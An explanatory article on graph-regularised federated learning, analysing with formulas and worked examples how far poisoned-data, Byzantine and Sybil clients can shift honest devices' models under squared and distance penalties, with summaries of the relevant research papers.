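# Robustness of Graph-Regularised Federated Learning to Unreliable and Poisoned Clients

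## What is graph-regularised federated learning, and who can corrupt it?

Federated learning trains machine-learning models on data that never leave the devices holding them. Participants such as phones, weather sensors, hospitals or banks exchange model parameters instead of raw records. In the best-known version, a server averages the parameters and sends one shared model back to everyone. Personalised federated learning gives each device its own model instead. Graph-regularised federated learning does this with a weighted graph, in which an edge between two devices means that their models should be similar. The training objective includes a penalty for differences between models joined by an edge. This penalty lets a device with little data benefit from its neighbours' data, but it also lets a broken or hostile neighbour shift that device's model.

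### Why couple the models at all

*Federated Learning* (Jung, 2026) uses the stations of the Finnish Meteorological Institute as a running example. The task at each station is to predict the day's maximum temperature from its own measurements. A station with a short record cannot do this well alone, because the number of data points should grow roughly in proportion to the number of model parameters. *Towards Model-Agnostic Federated Learning over Networks* (Jung, Abdurakhmanova and colleagues) addresses the same shortage. It proposes pooling similar local datasets when they are too small for a deep network or a linear model with many features.

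Training a single model across all devices is a poor solution when their data differ. *Learning to Collaborate Over Graphs* (Elbakary, Ben Issaid and Bennis, 2025) gives the example of banks in several countries that jointly train a model to detect fraud. Fraud varies by region and season, so a single model may miss patterns specific to each bank. The graph is a compromise between training separately and training one shared model, because it lets devices share with some others, to a degree that the designer can set.

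### The objective

Number the devices from 1 to n. Device i has a model with parameters wᵢ, a list of d numbers, and a loss Lᵢ(wᵢ), which is the average error of that model on the device's own data. Training looks for all the models at once, so as to make the following sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ Lᵢ(wᵢ) + α Σ Aᵢⱼ φ(wᵢ − wⱼ)

The second sum runs over the edges of the graph. The edge weight Aᵢⱼ specifies how alike devices i and j should be, the function φ penalises the difference between their models, and the coupling strength α sets the weight of this penalty relative to the local losses. Jung calls the problem generalised total variation minimisation, or GTVMin. His book mostly takes φ to be the squared length of the difference, ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖². The main alternative is the unsquared length, and a hostile neighbour affects the two differently.

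The squared penalty can be written using a single matrix, the graph Laplacian L_G. Its diagonal entry for device i is the device's degree dᵢ, the total weight of its edges, and its entry for a connected pair i and j is −Aᵢⱼ. If each model is a single number and w is the column vector of all n numbers, the penalty equals wᵀ L_G w. For models with more parameters, the same matrix applies to each parameter separately.

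The smallest eigenvalue of L_G is always zero, because the penalty is zero when every device has the same model. The second-smallest, λ₂, measures how well connected the graph is. It is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected, and adding an edge never lowers it. For example, three devices in a chain with edges of weight 1 have λ₂ = 1, and adding a third edge of weight 1 to form a triangle raises it to 3.

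What λ₂ does for training follows from a short argument. The squared penalty is always at least λ₂ times the sum of the squared distances between the models and their average w̄. Now hand every device one and the same model c. The penalty vanishes and the objective equals Σᵢ Lᵢ(c). The optimum cannot cost more than that, so for losses that are never negative

Σᵢ ‖wᵢ − w̄‖² ≤ Σᵢ Lᵢ(c) / (α λ₂).

Jung proves this for linear models when all the devices' data come from one true parameter vector, but the argument does not need that assumption. Doubling either the coupling strength or the connectivity halves the bound on how much the models can differ.

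At α = 0 the penalty disappears and every device trains alone. As α rises, the models become nearly equal over larger groups of devices, and as α → ∞ on a connected graph, they all converge to a single shared model. Schnoor and Tiomoko (2026), in *A Large-Dimensional Analysis of Least-Squares Federated Learning via Generalized Total Variation Minimization*, find that for least-squares regression this shared model minimises the equally weighted sum of the devices' losses. Since each loss is already an average over one device's data, a device with twenty records counts for as much as one with twenty thousand. Whether to weight honest devices equally is a matter of preference, but equal weighting also lets an attacker with hardly any data join and have as much weight as any other device.

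### One round of training

No central computer has to solve this problem. Jung gives an algorithm that runs in rounds, with all devices in step. At the start of a round each device sends its current model to its neighbours and receives theirs. It computes the gradient of its own loss, ∇Lᵢ(wᵢ), the direction in which the error on its own data rises fastest. To this it adds one term per neighbour, and then it takes a step of size η against the total:

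new wᵢ = wᵢ − η [ ∇Lᵢ(wᵢ) + 2α Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (wᵢ − wⱼ) ]

The next round opens with the sending of the new models.

As an invented example, suppose each model is a single number. A device's model is 10, and its two neighbours' models are 12 and 14. Both edges have weight 1, α is 0.5 and η is 0.1. The neighbour terms add up to 2 × 0.5 × (−2 − 4) = −6. If the gradient from the device's own data is 2, the total is −4 and the model moves to 10.4. If the second neighbour had sent 1,014 instead of 14, the model would have moved to 110.4.

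The formula includes no check on whether a message is plausible. The device uses only its own data, the weights of its edges and the messages it receives over them. Each wⱼ is multiplied by the fixed factor 2ηαAᵢⱼ, so an error in the message shifts the receiver's model in proportion. In later rounds the receiver's own loss counteracts this shift, and how much of it remains depends on how strongly the receiver's data constrain the model.

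### A server is the centre of a star

Many personalised methods have no visible graph. Each client trains its own model and pays a penalty for straying from one model at the server. Schnoor and Tiomoko list the global/local mixture of Hanzely and Richtárik (2020), pFedMe (2020) and Ditto (2021) among the methods that use such an anchor. The scheme is GTVMin on a star. Put the server at the centre, connect it to each client by an edge of weight 1, and give it a loss of zero because it has no data. With c for the server's model, the objective reads

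Σᵢ Lᵢ(wᵢ) + α Σᵢ ‖wᵢ − c‖²

and this is a pull of every client towards one server model. Jung draws the star for the case where all devices want the same global model, and the step to personal models is the substitution just made.

For given client models, the penalty is smallest when c is their plain average w̄. Substituting w̄ for c gives the penalty α Σᵢ ‖wᵢ − w̄‖², which equals α/n times the sum of squared differences over all pairs of clients. Pulling n clients towards their average therefore gives the same solution as regularising over a complete graph, in which every pair of clients shares an edge of weight 1/n. This makes any corrupted client a neighbour of every other client.

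The match is exact only if training fits the server's model and the personal models together. Ditto instead trains the server's model by ordinary federated averaging and pulls the personal models toward it, so the personal models never affect the server's model. A corrupted client in Ditto can therefore affect the others only through the server's model.

A server can also use a richer graph than a star. In the method of Elbakary and colleagues, clients communicate only with the server, which estimates their similarity, builds a graph among them, sorts them into communities and applies the Laplacian penalty within each community. The similarity graph then differs from the communication network, and an attacker may target either.

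### Where the idea came from

The penalty is older than federated learning. Schnoor and Tiomoko trace it to regularised multi-task learning, which Evgeniou and Pontil proposed in 2004 for fitting several related models at once. In 2015 Hallac and colleagues introduced the network lasso, which puts an unsquared penalty on the edges of a graph. In 2017 Smith and colleagues brought multi-task learning to federated devices, and Vanhaesebrouck and colleagues let devices learn personal models from their neighbours without a server. GTVMin includes these formulations as special cases. The others compare the parameters of neighbouring models, but an early form of GTVMin by Jung and colleagues compares their predictions on a common test set, so a decision tree and a linear model can be neighbours.

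In this line of work, the neighbours that cause harm are usually honest clients. Elbakary and colleagues worry about clients whose tasks are too different, because learning from them lowers accuracy. A corrupted neighbour may also lower accuracy, possibly on purpose.

### What can be corrupted

The mildest problems are technical faults, such as dead batteries, failed hardware and dropped wireless links. Jung offers two ways to account for them. The first treats each round as a correct step plus an error. If the correct step shrinks the distance to the solution by a factor κ below 1, old errors shrink by the same factor every round. Errors no larger than e then leave the models at most e/(1 − κ) from the solution in the long run, which is 10e for κ = 0.9. The second treats a dead link as a deleted edge. Training then solves the same problem on a graph with fewer edges, which still works well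 as long as that graph's λ₂ stays large. A star is more vulnerable than a well-connected graph because all training stops when its centre fails.

Bad data are harder to contain, because a device that runs the algorithm correctly will still spread their effects. A miscalibrated thermometer or a careless labeller gives the device the wrong loss function, and the device minimises it and sends the result to its neighbours.

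In data poisoning, an attacker chooses the errors, which Jung represents by changing a record's features to x + Δx and its label to y + Δy. He distinguishes label poisoning from clean-label attacks, which alter only the features. Poisoning and accidental noise both replace Lᵢ with another function, so the optimiser can't distinguish them, but an attacker can choose that function. How far it departs from the true Lᵢ depends on the share of poisoned records and the type of loss. For example, a few altered labels distort a model fitted with absolute error less than one fitted with squared error.

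Poisoning one device's data can also corrupt the updates of devices with clean data. In Jung's example, three devices form a chain and an attacker poisons the data of the first. This corrupts the first device's update, then the second's one round later, and the third's one round after that, although the second and third hold clean data. On a connected graph, the disturbance reaches every device within a number of rounds proportional to the graph's diameter, which is the number of steps between the two devices farthest apart, though it may be small by then.

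In distributed computing, a Byzantine device is one that does not have to follow the algorithm and may send any vector. It may have access to everything the other devices have sent, and it may send different vectors to different neighbours, which are unlikely to detect this unless they compare what they received. Jung's nearest counterpart is model poisoning, in which an attacker controls communication links and replaces the parameters in transit. Authenticating messages stops that attacker, but not a device that sends false parameters under its own identity.

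A guarantee against Byzantine devices also covers faults and poisoned data on those devices, because a Byzantine device can send any message, including those that faults or poisoned data would produce. A guarantee against faults or poisoned data does not cover Byzantine devices, but poisoning can give an attacker nearly as much control. In linear regression, for example, an attacker who can set the labels freely can choose a target model v and replace each label with v's prediction. Since v then fits the poisoned data perfectly, honest training on the device moves its model towards v. Only the regularisation that draws the model towards its neighbours' models, or a rule that rejects implausible labels, keeps it from reaching v.

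Attackers also differ in their goals. In Jung's classification, a denial-of-service attack pushes a device towards a model with a large loss on the device's own data. A backdoor attack keeps that loss small but makes the model produce outputs chosen by the attacker when an input contains a trigger. One of the book's exercises uses the hour from three to four in the morning as the trigger in a temperature model. A station that measures around the clock could detect this backdoor by checking its forecasts for each hour, but no test on a device's own data can find a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in those data. Jung's third class, attacks that extract private information, threatens confidentiality more than accuracy.

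An attacker can undermine defences that rely on an honest majority by registering many false clients, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. For instance, Jung argues that with an unsquared penalty, the centre of a star stays near the trustworthy models if these are in the majority. One attacker who registers a hundred invented clients can become the majority. On a star, each invented client gets an edge to the centre as soon as the server admits it. On a general graph, invented clients can affect honest ones only through the edges between them, so the effect of the attack depends heavily on who or what assigns the edges.

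### What counts as a successful defence

The defender wants the honest devices to end up with models that are accurate on new data from their own sources. The measure of success is the expected loss of each honest device's final model on such data, averaged over the honest devices. The average excludes hostile devices' models, and the quality of a shared model matters only where honest devices use it.

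This differs from requiring that an attack move the models as little as possible. Jung points out that a system which always returns the zero vector is perfectly insensitive to bad data but useless. A more demanding baseline is separate training (α = 0), which no neighbour can affect. If honest devices under attack do worse with the coupling than they would have done alone, the defence has failed, however gradually their accuracy declined, because they could have cut their edges. The upper baseline is coupled training among the honest devices only. The difference in accuracy between the two baselines is roughly the gain that a defence can protect, and it may be close to zero where devices have plenty of their own data.

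An average over devices can hide the harm to a corrupted device's neighbours, which usually suffer most, so an evaluation should also report the result for the worst-off honest device. Backdoors need a separate measure, the rate at which triggered inputs produce the attacker's output, because ordinary accuracy can stay high when a backdoor is present. A device with a broken sensor is hard to classify because it harms its neighbours, but its owner is honest and would like a good forecast. Some honest devices have unusual data, and from outside, their models can look much like an attacker's. A defence that excludes these devices, or pulls their models towards the majority, loses the accuracy that personal models were supposed to provide.

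## How far can one corrupted device move the others under a squared penalty?

Under a squared penalty, every honest model is a weighted average that gives the corrupted device some weight. This weight can be small, but it is positive whenever α is above zero, and nothing limits the value it multiplies. For the simplest learning task, estimating a mean, the weight has an exact formula.

### The influence matrix

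Suppose each device wants a single number, such as the average temperature at its station, and its own records average yᵢ. Give it the loss ½(wᵢ − yᵢ)², and put the penalty α(wᵢ − wⱼ)² on each edge. At the optimum the derivative with respect to every wᵢ is zero, so

wᵢ − yᵢ + 2α Σⱼ (wᵢ − wⱼ) = 0,

where the sum runs over the neighbours of device i. Written for all devices at once, this is (I + 2αL_G) w = y, with I the identity matrix, and its solution is

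w = M y, where M = (I + 2αL_G)⁻¹.

The entry Mᵢⱼ of the influence matrix M is the distance that model i moves when device j's data average rises by one.

Solving the first equation for wᵢ gives wᵢ = (yᵢ + 2α Σⱼ wⱼ) / (1 + 2αdᵢ), which is an average of the device's own data and its neighbours' models, with positive weights. The neighbours' models are averages of the same kind, so on a connected graph every device's data enter every model with positive weight. The weights in each row of M sum to one, because if every device holds the same y, every model must equal y.

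M is also symmetric, so its columns sum to one as well. Therefore, if one device's data average is wrong by 100, the shifts of all the models add up to exactly 100, for any α and any graph. Stronger coupling moves more of this total from the device with the bad data to the other devices.

In the chain of three devices with edges of weight 1 and α = 0.5, an error of 100 in the first device's data moves its own model by 62.5, the middle device's model by 25 and the last device's model by 12.5.

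### Ten devices and a lie of 100

On a complete graph of N devices with edges of weight 1, every off-diagonal entry of the inverse M is 2α/(1 + 2αN), and every diagonal entry is (1 + 2α)/(1 + 2αN). A device with poisoned data therefore has influence 2α/(1 + 2αN) on each honest device. This is always below 1/N, the influence it would have on a plain average of everyone's data.

A Byzantine device can do better by ignoring the algorithm and sending the same value b in every round. The honest devices then settle where their own data balance the pull of b and of each other. On the complete graph a change in b moves all honest models by the same amount, so the penalties between honest devices offer no resistance to it. If m is the shift per unit of b, the balance for one honest device is m + 2α(m − 1) = 0, and so

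m = 2α/(1 + 2α).

A stubborn device's influence does not depend on N, so it is the same whether there are nine honest devices or nine thousand. It tends to 1 as α grows.

Suppose N = 10 and all true averages are zero, so every model would be zero without the attack. The corrupted device either has data that average 100 or sends the value 100 in every round.

| α | Honest models, poisoned data | Poisoned device's own model | Honest models, fixed message |
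| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 55.0 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 14.3 | 66.7 |
| α → ∞ | 10 | 10 | 100 |

The poisoned device's neighbours pull its model back towards theirs. At α = 1 that model ends at 14.3, which is the value the device sends, and the honest models end at two thirds of that. The Byzantine device's neighbours also end at two thirds of what they receive, but they receive 100 because that device does not adjust to its neighbours. This lack of adjustment is the only difference between the two attacks in this example.

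Weakening the coupling reduces both kinds of influence roughly in proportion to α once α is small. It never caps them. An attacker who wants the honest models to move by 100 has to send 150 at α = 1, 1,100 at α = 0.05 and 50,100 at α = 0.001. Since one device is enough for any target, the smallest corrupted fraction that can move the result arbitrarily far is 1/N. This vanishes as the network grows, and statisticians accordingly say that the breakdown point is zero. It is zero for every α above zero on a connected graph, just as it is for an ordinary mean. (A penalty on plain distance limits the pull of each edge and behaves differently.)

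In practice a receiver would detect that a temperature of 50,100 degrees is wrong. If it discards messages outside some plausible range, the damage is at most the influence times the largest error that passes this check, so a low influence is useful even though the breakdown point stays at zero.

The influence also depends on the edge weights. With a server, every pair of clients effectively shares an edge of weight 1/N, so the influence of a fixed message is 2α/(N + 2α) and that of poisoned data is 2α/(N(1 + 2α)). For ten clients and α = 1, an error of 100 moves the honest models by 16.7 if it is in a fixed message and by 6.7 if it is in poisoned data. A client that sends a fixed message has less influence in a larger federation, but here too its influence tends to 1 as α grows.

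### From a mean to general models

For linear regression the same matrix reappears in a larger form. Schnoor and Tiomoko write the least-squares solution as H⁻¹b, with H = B + 2α(L_G ⊗ I). The symbol ⊗ I means that the Laplacian acts on each parameter separately. B is a block-diagonal matrix holding the average products of each device's features, and b holds the average product of each device's features and labels. If an attacker adds errors ε to the labels of device j, which has mⱼ records and feature matrix Xⱼ, model i moves by

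(H⁻¹)ᵢⱼ Xⱼ ε / mⱼ.

The shift at every device is linear in the label errors, so the breakdown point is still zero wherever the attacked device has any influence. Because the errors are divided by mⱼ, one bad label in a thousand has to be a thousand times as wrong to do as much damage as a device whose labels are all wrong. Estimating a mean is the special case of a single feature that always equals 1. Errors in the features are harder to trace because they change H as well as b.

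For linear models on a connected graph, Jung proves a bound on the sum of the squared shifts that disturbed labels cause across all the models, provided that the devices' combined features determine the parameters. The bound falls as αλ₂ grows, until it reaches a floor set by the data, which could suggest that strong coupling protects against poisoning.

The ten-device example shows that a smaller total shift does not mean less harm to the honest devices. With poisoned data and a lie of 100, the sum of squared shifts falls from 10,000 at α = 0 to 3,250 at α = 0.05 and about 1,020 at α = 1. The honest devices' part of that sum rises from 0 to 225 and then to 816. The total falls because the poisoned device's own model improves, which has some value if the device merely has a broken sensor. Against an attacker, only the honest devices' part matters, and it grows with every increase in α.

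### How much of a disturbance passes in one step

Losses other than squared error usually have no closed-form solution, but one can still bound how much of a disturbance gets through a single device. Jung does this for an update in which device i receives its neighbours' models, forms their weighted average v, and then minimises

Lᵢ(w) + αdᵢ ‖w − v‖².

The device fully solves this small problem in each round instead of taking one gradient step. Suppose its loss is strongly convex with coefficient σ, which means that the loss curves upwards at least as steeply as the parabola ½σ‖w‖² in every direction. If corrupted messages shift v by some distance, the theory of proximal operators guarantees that the new model shifts by at most that distance times

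1 / (1 + σ/(2αdᵢ)).

The factor compares σ, which measures how firmly the device's own data hold its model in place, with 2αdᵢ, which measures how firmly its neighbours pull on it. Jung recommends a large σ, a small α and small node degrees.

The bound concerns the neighbourhood average, and one corrupted neighbour controls only part of that average. In the ten-device example at α = 1, σ is 1 and each device has degree 9, so the factor is 18/19, or about 0.95. One neighbour supplies a ninth of the average. If it falsely reports 100 and all models start at zero, each honest model moves by 10.5 in the first round. The shift grows to 19.4 in the second round because the honest neighbours' messages now carry the error too. It reaches about 55 after ten rounds and converges to 66.7. A small one-step factor therefore does not guarantee a small final effect.

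A short argument turns the one-step bound into a bound on the end state, for any graph and any losses with strong convexity σ. Let a Byzantine device shift its fixed message by a distance D, and consider the honest device that ends up moving furthest, by s. Its honest neighbours have moved by no more than s. Let A be the weight of its edge to the attacker. The one-step bound then gives (σ + 2αdᵢ)s ≤ 2αA·D + 2α(dᵢ − A)s, and hence

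s ≤ D · 2αA / (σ + 2αA).

The most affected device must be a direct neighbour of the attacker, since A = 0 would force s = 0. With σ = 1 and A = 1, the bound equals the formula for the complete graph, so it can't be improved in general. The degree dᵢ cancels, so Jung's argument for small degrees, which applies when the whole neighbourhood average is disturbed, is weaker against a single corrupted device.

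### Why devices with good data resist better

In both bounds, a larger σ makes a device more resistant to disturbance. For least squares with the factor ½ in the loss, σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of average feature products. Roughly, it measures how tightly the device's data constrain the parameter combination they constrain least. A device with fewer records than parameters has σ = 0, because some combination of parameters does not affect its predictions for its own records. The one-step factor is then 1, so the device may pass on the full disturbance.

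More records make a device harder to move, but only up to a limit. For 100 independent features with unit variance, random matrix theory gives σ near 0.008 with 121 records, 0.25 with 400 and 0.81 with 10,000. If 2αdᵢ = 1, the factors are about 0.99, 0.80 and 0.55. The factor never falls below 0.5 in this example, because the loss is an average over records and σ levels off at 1. Ten thousand records from nearly identical days can leave a device as easy to move as a few hundred varied ones, so the variety of the data can matter more than the number of records.

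Summing the loss over records would make σ grow with the number of records, so a device with a long history would be hard to move. But summing would also give a poisoned device more influence if it had many records or falsely reported having them.

The weak directions also limit the claim that the influence of poisoned data never exceeds 1/N. The claim holds in the mean example because all ten devices have equally informative data. Suppose instead that one feature is always zero in the honest devices' records and varies only in the poisoned device's records. The honest losses then do not depend on that feature's coefficient, so on a connected graph, minimising the penalty gives every device the poisoned device's coefficient at any α above zero. The influence of the poisoned data is then 1. A backdoor can exploit this if its trigger never occurs in honest data.

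Deep networks have many such directions, and their losses are not convex. Neither bound covers them.

### Can poisoned data do as much as false messages?

The table uses the same false value for poisoned data and for a fixed message, which makes poisoned data look much milder. In the mean example, an attacker who can choose the data freely can reproduce any fixed message. Raising the device's data average by one raises its own model by its diagonal entry of M, so the attacker needs a data average equal to the desired message divided by that entry. With ten devices and α = 1, the entry is 1/7, so data averaging 700 make the device settle at 100 while it follows the algorithm. Its neighbours move by 66.7, as they would if a Byzantine device sent 100. At α = 0.05, the data need to average only 182. On any connected graph, the required average is at most N times the message.

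Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove more generally that data poisoning can replace any attack that uses false gradients. The theorem covers personalised federated learning in a convex setting with PAC guarantees, which roughly means that a device with enough honest data learns a nearly correct model with high probability. They also derive a practical attack from the theorem and report that it works very well against classical personalised methods.

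*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) points out that the equivalence holds only for plain averaging, not for servers that screen what they receive. This restriction matters little for a squared penalty, which is itself a form of plain averaging.

A limit on the data does restrict the attacker. A class label must come from a fixed list, whereas a temperature label can be any number. In *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) show how much such a limit helps. They study devices that train one shared model without a server. In each round, every device takes a gradient step on its own data and then replaces its model with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' models. The weights sum to one over the models each device averages, and also over the devices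 that use its model. Poisoned devices follow these rules but train on corrupted labels.

The analysis assumes smooth losses and two bounds on gradients. Honest devices' gradients differ from the honest average by at most ξ, which measures heterogeneity, and poisoned devices' gradients differ from it by at most A. If a fraction δ of all devices is poisoned, then after long training the squared gradient of the honest devices' average loss is of order

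δ²A².

The squared gradient would be zero at the ideal shared model. The graph does not appear in the expression, as long as it is connected, because weights that sum to one in both directions leave the average of all the models unchanged. The shifts in the mean example add up to the same total on every graph for the same reason. That example also reproduces the rate in the limit α → ∞. With δ = 0.1 and A = 100, the shared model is off by 10 and the squared gradient is 100, which equals δ²A².

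So the theorem does not contradict a breakdown point of zero, because it assumes that A is finite and the damage grows with A. In softmax regression, a standard linear classifier, the labels can change the gradient only by a bounded amount, so A is finite. With squared error and unrestricted labels, the attacker can make A arbitrarily large. The theorem also excludes Byzantine devices, whose messages need not come from any gradient.

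Peng and colleagues compare this plain averaging with robust aggregators, which are rules that discard or shrink messages far from the others. The best error such rules achieve under their conditions is of order δ_max²ξ², where δ_max is the largest poisoned share in any honest device's neighbourhood. When the devices' data differ so much that A and ξ are of the same order, plain averaging has error of order δ²ξ², where δ is the poisoned share of the whole network. Plain averaging therefore has the smaller error whenever δ is below δ_max. Matching lower bounds show that neither rate can be improved.

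The tests used ten devices, one with reversed labels (in the digit task, 0 became 9, 1 became 8, and so on). They trained softmax regression on handwritten digits and a deeper network on images from a hundred classes, over three different graphs. When each device held its own separate classes, plain averaging was among the best methods on one graph and the best on the other two. On those two, either a third of the worst neighbourhood was poisoned or the poisoned device separated honest devices from each other. When the data were alike across devices, plain averaging lost this advantage, and robust rules did better on one of the graphs. The attack was a fixed relabelling, so the tests don't measure what a poisoner could achieve by optimising the labels.

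Boudou and colleagues compare the two threats in a setting where the server does screen gradients. Again, all clients share one model. Of n clients, f are corrupted, and the server averages the set of n − f gradients whose largest spread in any direction is smallest. The losses are convex and smooth, with bounded gradients. The theorems bound uniform stability rather than the shift in the model. Uniform stability measures how much the loss on any data point can change when someone replaces a single honest training record. A stable method cannot do much worse on new data than on its training data.

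Corruption worsens the stability bound by an added term. Leaving aside a factor for step size and length of training, that term is of order

- f/(n − f) for poisoned data, with a matching lower bound;
- √(f/(n − f)) for Byzantine clients, with a matching lower bound once f is at least n/3 and stays a fixed proportion below n/2.

As f approaches n/2, the Byzantine term grows at least as fast as √(f/(n − 2f)). In a worst case that Boudou and colleagues construct, the error on new data relative to training data is larger under Byzantine clients by a factor of order (n − f)/√(f(n − 2f)). That expression equals 2 at f = n/3 and exceeds √n/2 when f is close to n/2.

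In the construction, half the honest clients pull the model one way and half the other. The Byzantine clients send values just far enough beyond those of one half to pull harder without being discarded, and the server drops the other half as outliers. If a single honest record changes, the Byzantine clients detect this in the traffic and switch to absurd values, which the server rejects, and training drifts the other way. Poisoned clients can't do this, because they have to choose their data before training starts and the loss function limits the gradients those data can produce.

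One corrupted device among ten falls in the range f < n/3, where the upper bound for Byzantine clients is still √(f/(n − f)) but nobody has proved a matching lower bound. For f = 1 and n = 10, √(f/(n − f)) is 0.33 and f/(n − f) is 0.11. In simulations of their construction with 15 clients, Boudou and colleagues found a larger generalisation error under the Byzantine attack for every f from 1 to 7. It is not known whether the gap at small f is a constant factor or a difference in rate.

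Neither these rates nor those of Peng and colleagues apply directly to personal models, where α is finite and each device keeps its own model. The mean example suggests that poisoned data would still move the other models less than a fixed message would. If receivers accept only values between −100 and 100, and a device's data must lie in the same range, then at α = 1 poisoned data can move the other nine models by at most 9.5, while a fixed message can move them by up to 66.7.

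Boudou and colleagues propose closing this gap with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that would let a client prove, without revealing its data, that the data lie within a permitted range and that its updates follow from the dataset it committed to at the start. A Byzantine client could then do no more harm than poisoned data can, but the proofs would not show whether data within the permitted range are true.

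## Does a penalty on plain distance limit what an attacker can do?

A penalty on plain distance limits what an attacker can do, provided each honest device has data of its own to hold its model in place. The penalty on an edge between devices i and j is λ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖, the distance between the two models times the coupling strength λ. Its slope is λ at every distance, so a neighbour that reports a model at 1,000 pulls as hard as one that reports a model at 14. Under a squared penalty, the pull grows with the distance between the models.

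### The λf bound

Return to the mean example, where device i has the loss ½(wᵢ − yᵢ)² and every edge has weight 1. At the optimum,

wᵢ − yᵢ + λ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ = 0.

Here sᵢⱼ is 1 if wᵢ > wⱼ and −1 if wᵢ < wⱼ. If wᵢ = wⱼ, sᵢⱼ can be any number between −1 and 1 that satisfies the equations, with sⱼᵢ = −sᵢⱼ.

Now add these equations over the h honest devices. Every edge between two honest devices contributes sᵢⱼ and −sᵢⱼ, which cancel, so only the edges to attackers remain. If f attackers each have an edge to all h honest devices, those edges contribute at most λfh in total. Dividing by h gives

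|average honest model − average of the honest data| ≤ λf.

The bound does not depend on the attackers' messages, so it holds even if they send different values to different neighbours. Changing the messages from round to round does not help them either, because a training step of size η moves the honest average a fraction η of the way back to the average of the honest data, and the attackers can push it away by at most ηλf. Once the honest average is within λf of the average of the honest data, it stays there. On other graphs, the same calculation gives a bound of λ times the number of edges between attackers and honest devices, divided by h.

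For other losses, suppose that every honest loss is strongly convex with coefficient σ, and that device i has bᵢ hostile neighbours sending fixed messages. These neighbours exert a force of at most λbᵢ on device i. A force of size F moves the minimum of an objective with curvature σ by at most F/σ. So, compared with training among the honest devices only, the squared shifts of the honest models add up to at most

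λ² Σᵢ bᵢ² / σ².

A cruder bound applies to each device separately. Its dᵢ neighbours together pull on its model with a force of at most λdᵢ, so the model ends within λdᵢ/σ of the one the device would have learned alone, even if every neighbour is hostile.

### The price of exact merging

A small λ makes all these bounds small, but it also weakens the coupling between honest devices. The λ needed depends on how closely the honest models should agree. Unusually, the distance penalty makes the honest models exactly equal once λ exceeds a certain threshold.

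The threshold can be understood by treating each edge as carrying a correction of at most λ from one device to another. To settle at the overall average ȳ, device i needs a total correction of yᵢ − ȳ. *Robust Consensus in Distributed Networks using Total Variation* (Ben-Ameur, Bianchi and Jakubowicz, 2013) proved that all models merge at ȳ exactly when, for every group of devices, the sum of yᵢ − ȳ has absolute value at most λ times the number of edges leaving the group. A group with unusual data and few outside connections therefore needs a large λ.

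On a complete graph of h honest devices, let the edge between i and j carry (yᵢ − yⱼ)/h. Summed over all j, this gives device i the correction yᵢ − ȳ that it needs. No edge carries more than 1/h times the gap between the largest and smallest local means, so any λ of at least that size guarantees exact merging. This threshold can't be lowered in general, because a smaller λ fails when the devices form two groups, each with a single value.

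With nine honest devices and a spread of 2 between the largest and smallest means, λ = 2/9, or about 0.222, is enough to merge the devices' models. One attacker linked to all nine can then shift their average by at most 0.222, whatever it sends. If it sends everyone the same value, the models stay merged, because an equal push on all of them doesn't change their differences. If it sends high values to some and low values to others, they may separate. Preventing this requires a λ of at least spread/(h − 2f), or about 0.286 here, which raises the largest possible shift to the same value.

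Under a squared penalty, the honest models move closer together as α grows but never meet at any finite α, unless their data already agree. Reducing the spread from 2 to 0.1 with the attacker present requires an α of 0.95. The attacker's influence is then 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66. The table gives the shift in the honest average for the case where that average would be zero without the attack.

| Value the attacker sends | Squared penalty, α = 0.95 | Distance penalty, λ = 0.222 |
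| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.066 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.222 |
| 100 | 65.5 | 0.222 |
| 10,000 | 6,552 | 0.222 |

The first row shows a weakness of the distance penalty. When a lie is smaller than λf, the honest devices adopt all of it, whereas under the squared penalty they adopt only two thirds. A modest lie that points the same way in every round works as well as a huge one.

Poisoned data have the same effect here as false messages. Suppose the tenth device follows the algorithm but its data average 100. The nine honest models again move by 0.222 each, while the poisoned device's own model ends at 98, because its nine neighbours can pull it back by only 9 × 0.222 = 2. Under a squared penalty, the neighbours would correct most of its error, but their own models would become less accurate. So the distance penalty protects the other devices from one with a broken sensor but hardly improves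 that device's own forecast.

### Total variation consensus

Ben-Ameur and colleagues took the penalty and its name, total variation, from image processing, where it removes noise while keeping sharp edges. They wanted agents to agree on a single value. They first showed that the usual method, in which agents repeatedly average their values with their neighbours', fails completely against one stubborn agent that never changes its value, because the final state depends only on that agent.

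Ben-Ameur and colleagues proved the λf result for the total variation penalty with λ above the merging threshold, when every stubborn agent is linked to all the regular agents and holds the same value a. If a is within λf of the regular agents' average, the regular agents all settle on a. Otherwise they all settle λf away from their own average, in the direction of a. Ben-Ameur and colleagues could not solve the problem explicitly for other graphs. The sum over honest devices covers those graphs, but it limits only the average of the models, not how far the worst-placed device moves.

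They simulated a complete graph of 99 agents, one of them stubborn. The regular agents' average was 0.1284, and λ was 0.05, well above the merging threshold of 0.0133. When the stubborn agent held 10, the others agreed on 0.1784, and when it held −10, they agreed on 0.0784. When it held 0.16, they adopted 0.16. These results confirm the formula, but only for a complete graph and a constant false value, the case in which it was already proved.

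The paper presents two algorithms. In the first, the subgradient method, each agent moves by a fixed amount towards each neighbour, whatever the distance. The second is a version of the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a standard way to split an optimisation problem among machines. In this version, each agent keeps a running total of its past differences from each neighbour and caps it at a fixed value. ADMM was much faster. When the agents sought the median instead of the mean, it reached the target after about 350 rounds, while the subgradient method had not converged after 2,000.

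### A device with no data

A device without data has no loss of its own, so it minimises only the sum of its distances to its neighbours' models. The minimum is at the geometric median of those models, which for single numbers is the ordinary median. The coupling strength λ no longer matters, because multiplying the whole objective by λ doesn't move its minimum.

Suppose three honest neighbours report 9, 10 and 11 and two attackers report 1,000. The mean is 406, but the median, which minimises the sum of distances to the reports, is 11. If a third attacker also reports 1,000, every value from 11 to 1,000 minimises the sum, and with a fourth the minimum is at 1,000. Attackers who make up half the neighbours of a device with no data of its own can therefore move its estimate arbitrarily far.

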